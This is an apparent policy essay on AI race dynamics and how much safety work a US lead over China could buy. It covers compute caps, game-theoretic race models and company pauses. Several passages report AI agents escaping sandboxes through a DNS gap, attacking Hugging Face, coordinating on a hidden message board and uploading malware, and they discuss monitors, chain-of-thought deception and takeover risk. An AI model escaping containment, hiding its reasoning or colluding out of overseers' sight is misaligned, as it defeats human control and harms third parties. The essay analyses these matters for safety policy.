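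Restricting compute would gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable, compared with 64% in their example of a company today, and that auditors check how they use the rest. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosion in AI capabilities by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run, and suggests that combining them would be ideal.

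An earlier model supports making compute the target of restrictions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a length that doubles every 5.5 months would double every 11. This assumes that algorithms also improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. The paper tests its theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds the predicted relation between training compute and task length. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how researchers would respond to a shortage, since they might find ways to use compute more efficiently.

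The AI Futures Project warned in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that nobody should trust this or any other model completely. *AI Takeoff* (2026), a rival version by ronbodkin, shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. It assumes that AI will be slow to learn which research results will hold up in real use, because that is hard to measure. AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029. If this kind of judgment improves as fast as it does in the AI Futures model, the date moves to June 2027. This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, four times the longest delay that Lifland expects from a waiting period. The modelled delays may be steadier than the dates because they are differences between two runs of the same model, but they still depend on how strongly AI speeds up research.

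The writer Ramez Naam is among those who doubt that speed-up, as he argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). If he is right, a waiting period would delay very little, and little would be lost by imposing it, because the new models it holds back would not have sped up research much. Lifland and colleagues count this in favour of such rules, which have the largest effect when progress is fast and dangerous. Lifland's group would go further and let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

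If China did not slow down, an American delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up all of a three-month lead, or about half of an eight-month one. If 30% of China's progress came from copying American work, the same delay would shorten the lead by only about 2.5 to 3.5 months. The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain is longer than any current estimate of the raw lead, and would be available only if Lifland and colleagues are right that China would need about a year to catch up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which no American lead could provide, so he wants an agreement with China.

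### Whether compute can replace months

According to Parrack, America's 9-to-1 advantage in compute offers a way around this problem. He would limit research, for instance by capping the compute used for it, while continuing to use AI in the economy.

A leading American company's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart does not make its research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack puts the gain in speed at about 1.9 times when both sides have equally capable models. The formula that Tadepalli uses gives a similar answer. In it, software progress is proportional to

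(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

so 3.5 times the compute with the same amount of labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If the extra compute also runs more AI researchers, labour rises too and the advantage is larger.

An American company could therefore match a Chinese rival's pace with about 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5), even after using up its whole lead, leaving 71% for safety work, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute on research as its rival, it would pull ahead and still have 43% left. In the formula for time until overtaken, the leader's speed would equal the follower's in the first case and exceed it in the second, so the follower would never overtake. Even a close race would then leave room for safety work, as long as the leader could do it with spare compute and without stopping.

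If American companies really do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, though, their lead should be growing. China would be moving at 0.53 of the American speed (1 ÷ 1.9) and falling almost six months further behind each year, but the measured gap hasn't grown like that. One explanation is that China makes up the difference by copying. In that case, if American companies stopped completely, China would slow to about 0.53 of their current speed, and a six-month lead would last 11 months, close to the year that Lifland and colleagues expect. The other explanation is that following is easier than leading, even without copying, or that compute matters less than Parrack thinks. Then his 1.9 is too high for this purpose, and a company that gave up its lead might struggle to win it back. We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap alone.

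Parrack also doubts that racing is the fastest way to make progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A company that loses two months a year to such setbacks averages 83% of the speed it would have without them, and a careful rival could match that without racing. But OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic by the middle of November despite its setbacks, so they can't have slowed it much. The AI Futures model would predict this if most of OpenAI's research continued during the pauses.

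Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies remained divided. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, takes this possibility seriously, arguing that concentrated compute matters rather than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. Parrack answers that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier company could match it with a small fraction of its own compute.

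That is hard to reconcile with his other figures. Suppose the leading Chinese company has a third of China's compute. An American company with 3.5 times that company's compute would have only slightly more than all of China. It would need 43% of its compute to match a project that used half of China's, and 86% to match one that used all of it, leaving little for anything else. Pooling is therefore a serious problem for a single American company, but less so for the United States, which could pool compute too. The problem should also become less serious with time. CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and at that scale China's total compute would limit it again.

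Export controls might also fail while America is going slowly. Parrack holds that the United States can work to reduce the strategic risks of pacing, but this risk depends on decisions that could go the other way. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a reported plan to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. One of them, Nvidia's H200, has about 32% more processing power than China's best chip. The article notes that such controls do not protect America's relative advantage in compute. If that advantage halved, an American company would have 1.75 times its rival's compute and would do research only about 1.3 times as fast. Matching the rival's pace would take 57% of the company's compute instead of 29%. Pacing would still be possible, but it would leave much less compute for safety. Chips take months to deliver and install, so a government that is watching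 would have some time to react, which it would not have after a theft of weights.

The remaining danger is that America loses its lead by accident and China pulls ahead. Judging by Parrack's figures, America could recover. If China were two months ahead and American research moved 1.9 times as fast, America would catch up in a little over two months (2 ÷ 0.9). Meanwhile, in his account, it would still have enough AI systems to field several defenders against every Chinese attacker. This argument is good as long as progress is steady and the US government quickly notices that China is ahead. It is much weaker during recursive self-improvement, because the 1.9 figure assumes equally capable models, and China would now have the better models for doing AI research. The US government might also notice late, since it can't test models that Chinese companies keep to themselves.

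## What safety work can be done in months

The third premise of the argument is that safety work materially lowers the risk if the leader uses its extra months for it, or has enough spare compute to do it without stopping development. Whether this is true depends on the kind of work. Testing a model and reporting the results causes little delay. Closing a security hole may take weeks or months of engineering. Nobody has yet shown that a system more capable than its overseers is aligned, so that could take any length of time.

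Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in building a system safely. A developer that delays its work for safety uses up its lead directly. If it diverts compute or staff to safety instead, it loses some speed, but the loss may be small enough to sustain for years.

### Testing and reporting

The most discussed American AI safety bills of 2025 called for work that would cost companies little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball. These measures would have the largest companies publish their safety policies, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government about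 any model that could.

Alexander estimates the cost of the tests from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a company would spend $25 million to do the same work itself. He estimates that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested counting it as 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for rules that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America could otherwise have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

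In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but disagrees with the conclusion. He argues that a company can't keep safety staff separate from the rest of its work, because other people have to wait for them and every round of work slows down. He compares them to Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. He thinks the department's strain on the business is far greater than its 2.5% share of the staff, though he accepts that Facebook presumably finds its lawyers worth the trouble.

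Alexander's 1 to 2% is a share of money. If it were also a share of time, a company would lose four to seven days a year. If friction made the loss ten times as large, it would be five to ten weeks, and the upper end is most of a three-month lead. Krishnan gives no multiple, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration, though Alexander allows that he could be wrong by that much. Some of the work would also bring benefits that offset the burden. Krishnan regards a lot of AI safety as ordinary engineering that customers want anyway, and Alexander points out that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights, which should make theft harder.

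Even a close race is therefore a weak excuse for going without rules like these. It is a stronger argument against Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, because the purpose of that period is to cause delay.

### Repairs that take weeks

GPT-4 is the best-known early case of a company holding back a finished model. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In that time, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content, but users soon found prompts that got round the refusals. This work made a known fault much rarer without removing it, which was tolerable in a chatbot that could do little by itself.

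By 2026 a model could do harm while its developer was still training and testing it, so delaying the release was no longer enough to prevent it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon let them run code again in a more limited way, then decided job by job what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release.

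OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes what its engineers were doing meanwhile. They had begun to put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code, and had changed the network so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. They removed shared services that an agent might exploit. They also extended monitoring, which had concentrated on the jobs OpenAI considered riskiest. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the job if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

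Two weeks was not long enough for all of this. On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a new model that OpenAI suspected had dangerous hacking skills. The company needed until September 1 to determine whether it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

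OpenAI will have to keep spending compute on the monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. If that overhead applied to all research compute, OpenAI's research would run at about 92% of its old speed by Tadepalli's formula (1 ÷ 1.2^0.45), a loss of about a month a year. The true loss should be smaller, since some work, such as pretraining, needs no such monitoring. But it could still be several times the loss Alexander allowed for the bills.

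Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that it would be hard to say whether the new safeguards were adequate until OpenAI fully explained the July attack. Then, on September 20, another agent got out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment. Its task was to look up information, and it had tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then reached a public chatbot because the sandbox did not properly filter DNS, the system that turns web addresses into numbers.

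A month after OpenAI announced stronger isolation, an agent escaped through a hole the engineers had missed. The monitoring worked much better. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers had it three minutes later. Before the July attack, Forlini reports, the agents had used their message board for months without OpenAI's employees knowing.

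OpenAI paused again, this time for 11 days. It blocked the gap in two separate layers of defence and resumed on October 1, in offline environments (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). Later that month it announced that its frontier models would no longer have any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and its strongest models were continually testing the containment.

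These are substantial repairs for a few weeks of lost training. Cutting the connection protects against a whole class of escapes, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and the engineers did not have to understand why the agent tried to escape. They have had less success in training it not to try. The training run already penalised this sort of escape, and the agent escaped anyway. OpenAI abandoned the run and said it would start a new one with more alignment training. That may work, but the September pause is evidence about containment, and we can learn little from it about how long it takes to train the behaviour away.

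Anthropic also did safety work in a matter of weeks. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that the company paused some of its advanced training. Its staff reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, all made possible by a mistake in setting up the test networks. In one case, a Claude model had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. The two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

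In November, Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons, which were chiefly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lifland estimates that a delay like this hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, but better security could still protect everything Anthropic trains afterwards. Nobody will know before the model exists whether six weeks was enough for either purpose.

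### A head start for defenders

A company can also use its lead to give people who defend computer systems access to a new model before attackers have anything like it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

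Finding the flaws was faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the project, it said developers had not yet patched the great majority of the flaws the model had found. They had to patch the rest before attackers got a similar model.

That gave them about seven months, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Britain's AI Security Institute found that model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview. A maintainer who receives a report must confirm the flaw, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. A longer lead would give them more time to do this. More maintainers, or AI tools that deliver tested repairs with the reports, would help them fix more flaws in the same time.

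### Why alignment has no timetable

An engineer who closes a gap in a sandbox can test the fix by attacking the sandbox again. Alignment is harder to check because someone has to predict what a model will do in situations that no test has covered, including ones where it is too powerful for anyone to stop. Overseers can find mistakes in the work of a model weaker than they are, but they may not be able to tell a stronger model's good plan from a cleverly disguised bad one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

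If developers train a model further by penalising it whenever they catch it cheating, it may stop cheating or learn to cheat where they don't look. OpenAI hopes to tell which has happened by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Forlini notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text doesn't reliably show a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knows of the problem and has designed its training to give models as little reason as possible to lie in this text. That lowers the risk, but the evidence that it has worked comes largely from the chain of thought itself.

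Other dangerous industries deal with such doubts by writing a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, presents safety cases as a goal. The company thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An AI developer that has finished its case for one model soon has another that behaves differently, whereas an aircraft maker can bend a wing until it breaks and then build thousands like it.

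A pause for alignment research is hard to plan. A company can say what its engineers will have built after six weeks of work on a sandbox, but it can't say whether six weeks of alignment research will produce an answer.

### How much time people think it would take

Several people have estimated how much time alignment needs. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) instead asks what to do with whatever time there is. His plans differ in how much governments and companies are willing to sacrifice.

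| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries that cooperate closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone | None |

Greenblatt personally estimates the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Extra time accounts for only part of the difference. In a world that agrees on Plan A, governments also take the danger seriously, companies share what they learn, and nobody needs to skimp on safety to stay ahead. A company with a ten-year lead over its rivals would not necessarily reduce the risk as much.

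The present American lead of three to eight months falls within Plan C. Under that plan, a company would use the lead to prepare a handoff, the point at which AI systems take over the research and the big decisions from people. Greenblatt expects the handoff to be quick and possibly "janky". The AI 2040 roadmap, a rough draft of advice for a company in this position, assumes that the company leads by 1 to 12 months and is responsible enough to slow down for several months, but still leans by default towards pressing on and accepting a large risk in order to win. AI 2040 considers takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows its advice, and it expects real companies to behave less sensibly than that.

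Amodei is more hopeful, believing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland says the AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary, even taking into account the companies' plans to use AI for safety research. Amodei and Lifland's group disagree partly about the target. The group wants the risk to be very small, and wants high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned before anyone builds it. If an extra year or two cut the risk from a hypothetical 30% to 10%, that would be a great reduction, but the remaining risk would still be much higher than the group wants.

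They also differ on the facts. Amodei writes in his November essay that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small. He hardly mentions international coordination there, and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Since no national lead would last many years, Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to get a deal with China, and if that failed, continue as slowly as the United States could without losing.

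The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, rejects the idea of a timetable for safety work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue that engineers in most fields learn from their failures, but that the first serious failure with a superintelligent system would leave nobody to learn from it. Methods that researchers developed on weaker systems would therefore have to work on a much stronger one at the first attempt. MIRI wants an international halt for as long as it takes, with governments tracking the chips.

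The events of 2026 partly support this argument, since a penalty that should have prevented an escape did not. But they also count against it, because weaker systems misbehaved first, in the open, and their developers learned something and changed their methods. The main dispute is over how much of that learning will carry over to far stronger systems, and a few more months of incidents won't settle it. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown can make a significant difference. He disagrees with people who would give up on technical safety work and campaign only for restraint.

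None of these people thinks a few months would be enough to be confident about a superintelligent system. Those who see the most value in a short lead, including Greenblatt, hope to use it for the smaller goal of making AI systems trustworthy enough to continue the safety work.

### How much AI could speed up the work

A lead of months looks less hopeless if AI systems can do years of safety research in that time. Carlsmith considers this important because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. He adds that the amount of time the AI systems have still matters.

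An illustrative calculation shows why. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that people working without AI would need 60 months for all the safety work that a certain model requires. AI speeds up most of it 20 times, but a share *s* of the work takes as long as ever. If the two parts follow one another,

time needed = 60 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 20).

| Share that AI cannot speed up | Time needed |
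|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| 5% | 5.9 months |
| 10% | 8.7 months |
| 20% | 14.4 months |

With a six-month lead, the company can finish if the share of the work that AI can't speed up is 5%, but it would be far from finishing if that share is 20%. A three-month lead is enough only if AI speeds up everything. Faster AI doesn't help much. If the systems worked 100 times as fast as people rather than 20 times, the programme with a 20% share would still take 12.5 months, because AI can't speed up 12 of them. Halving the share would save almost three times as much time as the faster AI would.

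Nobody knows what share of alignment work AI could do, or whether all of the work would take five years. That share probably includes writing the code for experiments, reading through hundreds of thousands of test runs, and attacking a sandbox to find its gaps, all of which AI should be good at. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. In all these tasks, a person or a program can quickly check whether the result is right.

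Experiments on large models are hard to speed up with AI, because the chips limit how fast a training run can go, however capable the system that designed it. Work that depends on other people is hard to speed up too. Glasswing is a small-scale example, in which a model found flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. Secure data centres also need people to build them. An outside evaluator checking a company's claims has to read the evidence, and can't hand all of that reading to the company's own AI without defeating the purpose.

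The same difficulty arises within the company. If researchers aren't sure that a model is aligned, they have to check its alignment research, since a misaligned model might omit an awkward result or suggest a method that leaves its own faults in place. When the model works 20 times as fast, unread research piles up 20 times as fast, and the pace of the programme depends on how quickly people can understand that research. Researchers can have models check one another, which helps as long as the models don't share a fault or cooperate with one another, and hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

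Another reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research sooner than alignment research is that capabilities are easier to measure. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can give it a test and look at the score, but no such score exists for whether the model would stay obedient if it had the chance to take control. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with clear scores, so during rapid progress capabilities may advance faster than alignment and raise the safety tax just when safety matters most. The tax would be highest in this period and might fall much later, once very capable systems had worked out reliable methods that anyone could copy.

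### Early months and late months

If AI does more of the safety work each year, the same lead is worth more later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI makes safety researchers twice as productive today and ten times as productive in a year. A six-month pause would yield 12 months' worth of unaided human research if it happened now, and 60 months' worth if it happened a year from now. In the later pause, researchers would also have stronger models to study, closer to the ones they are worried about.

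For this reason, the AI 2040 roadmap recommends that the leading company normally wait to pause until its models are just capable enough that they could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy. The company should then spend most of its lead making them trustworthy, and save some of it so that the AI systems have time to work carefully once they take over. The plan depends on the risk being fairly low until the pause, provided the company monitors and restricts its models well.

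If that condition fails, a company could pause when it might not be able to control a smarter model. The authors think it should probably accept some risk of losing control and carry on, to leave more time later for making the handoff safe. A company with a very long lead can stop early and still have time left at the critical point. Poor security can be another reason to slow down early. If China advances mainly by taking American models and methods, an early slowdown uses up almost none of the lead, and the United States could move at the speed China would manage by itself.

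The authors also consider having the company build stronger models before it stops. These might do better safety research, which could make them worth building if the company could control them. The authors mostly advise against it because they expect human understanding to limit the research by then. A more capable model would produce more results that the staff had no time to check.

Saving the lead for later does little to shorten the work that AI can't speed up. In the 60-month example with a 20% share, that work takes 12 of the 14.4 months, so a company with a six-month lead would need to finish more than eight months of it before its pause began. Security engineering, better monitoring and hiring outside evaluators can start early, and the companies' repairs in 2026 were largely of this sort. Alignment experiments on a new model have to wait until the model exists.

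## Whether a leader would spend its lead

The fourth premise is that a leader would use its lead for safety work. A leader could still prefer to press on, even if it were months ahead, able to slow down without losing its place, and sure of what to do with the time. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of races that show what would make a self-interested leader careful. The companies' conduct since September 2026 has also provided some evidence.

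### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the race dynamic in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. As in the simple version of Bostrom's model, each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

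Suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it uses all the room that its lead and the follower's precautions give it:

*s*₁ = Δ + *s*₂.

The follower could still win by taking slightly fewer precautions than *s*₂, which would be worth about *s*₂ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*₁. It stops cutting when the two are equal, at *s*₂ = (1 − *e*) × *s*₁. Putting this into the first equation gives

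*s*₁ = Δ ÷ *e*,

or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 60% |

A gap of 1 would be just enough for the leader to take full precautions. If these precautions took a year, a gap of 0.05 would be a lead of about 18 days, and a gap of 0.4 would be a lead of nearly five months.

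In every row the leader spends its whole lead, because in the model winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real company can turn a wide margin into customers and investors, so the model assumes much of the fourth premise rather than showing it to be true. The more useful result is that halving the enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling the gap would.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. For two teams at enmity 1, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

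A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting precautions would mostly spoil a victory it might have had without cutting them. A team that knows only that it is weak will gamble, but it wins only if its rival is weak too. When every team's strength is known to all, two strong teams that are close will both cut their precautions. With less enmity, this full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. Under full knowledge, adding teams makes things worse because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. With five teams instead of two, the 42% becomes 67%.

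Frontier AI is fairly near the case of full knowledge, since anyone can test a rival's released models. But the model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version,

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions buys little, so even teams that are level take more care. In an example with high enmity, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, it is safer, because teams that find they are far apart compete less.

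The danger of a close race depends on whether a small lead can decide the winner. In November, an eight-day lead did not decide the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead much more decisive, and if the companies expected that, they would have a stronger reason to skimp on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because a team can no longer protect itself by being careful. AI seems closer to this version, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test even though OpenAI hadn't won the race.

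### Followers that gamble

In the first model a wider gap always makes the race safer, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that it can make the race more dangerous. In this second model, each side learns as the race goes on and can deploy a technology before it fully understands the risks. A hostile follower that is behind but still has a chance may deploy early because it expects to lose otherwise. If it had caught up, it could have built an equally powerful technology more safely.

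A simplified calculation shows when such a gamble pays. Suppose that cutting corners gives the follower a chance *p* of winning and a chance *q* of causing a disaster, and that otherwise the leader wins safely. On the same scale of values as before, the follower gains by gambling if

*e* > *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

A follower with a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing disaster gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If it has only a 2% chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.83. A follower that is hopelessly behind therefore tends to give up, and the most dangerous follower is a hostile one that still has a real chance of winning.

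The two models give different results because Armstrong and colleagues hold each team's capability fixed, so no team learns anything by waiting. Frontier developers do learn as they go, which makes the later model more realistic in this respect. If that model applies to China, a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is Anthropic's goal, could make the American companies more careful and the Chinese ones less careful. The case for a longer lead leaves out the effect on the Chinese companies.

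Followers also act on what they believe about the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits their model but doesn't test it, because they chose the case as an illustration.

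In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players took no more care when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Players' general attitude to risk also didn't predict their choices.

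The pattern in the title came from a search through the data after the experiment. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Being ahead made players more careful if both sides had just played safe, though this result is statistically fragile and disappears in one version of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate is that being ahead made them slightly less careful. That is a poor sign for a plan to race ahead now and be careful later, but how people play for small sums is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

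### What newer models add

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It assumes that a disaster would hurt every racer, and would hurt each one just as much whoever caused it. The disaster, however severe, therefore cancels out when each racer compares racing with waiting, leaving only the fear that the other side will get there first. This result no longer holds if a careful leader is less likely to cause a disaster, as in the models above, because the leader then has a selfish reason to slow down.

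*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to Amodei's first essay and asks when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In the paper's game, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to full. A safety threshold sets how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous, and the danger depends on how far the best model has gone past it. In the pattern of play the paper examines, the follower always races. The leader races to a chosen distance past the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, they both pause unless they have gone too far past the threshold, in which case they both race.

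This comes closest to the fourth premise, since the leader spends its lead out of self-interest. But the leader stops at the point that suits it, which is some way past what is safe. Firms would slow down more readily if they counted the damage to everyone else as their own.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews several of these models, reports that Fudenberg and Koh found pacing harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. The 2013 model gave the seemingly opposite result, that ignorance is safer, because each team in it chooses only once, so knowledge only helps a team judge how many corners it must cut. When firms choose repeatedly, each can slow down on condition that the other does too, but only if it can see whether the other has.

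The number of firms also matters. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies expect to gain on average from building the technology until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which they race even though they expect to lose. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed. Mergers could therefore sometimes make the race safer, even though they raise concerns about monopoly.

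### A race inside a race

Ferguson (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that there are two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

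The formula Δ ÷ *e* shows how much the difference matters. If full precautions again take a year and the enmity is 0.5, a leader about six months ahead, as America is of China, would take all of them. Anthropic, whose lead over OpenAI in November was at most eight days, would take about 4% of them. Even if the two companies hardly cared which of them won, with an enmity of 0.1, Anthropic would take only 22%. The leading company's choice depends on its lead over its closest rival, which here is another American company, so America's lead over China doesn't affect it.

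No single company holds the national lead, so none can decide alone to use it for safety work. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a leading company with two strong competitors, each one month behind. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the leader had no such American rivals, and in one of the two endings it found that its best model was misaligned and shut it down. A company with two rivals a month behind would have far more to lose by doing the same.

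The United States as a whole could slow down without falling behind, even though no one company could do so alone. This is the argument for the companies to coordinate, or for the government to make them.

### Amodei's three steps and the proposed law

Amodei set out the steps in his September essay. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

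Evaluators are needed first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. In the models' terms, evaluators move the race towards full knowledge. That knowledge could make companies less careful if they used it only to see how close their rivals were. It helps if the companies have also agreed on what to do with it.

In November Amodei added an outline for legislation with five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

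| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or an internal training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| A speed limit | A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help build the next one |
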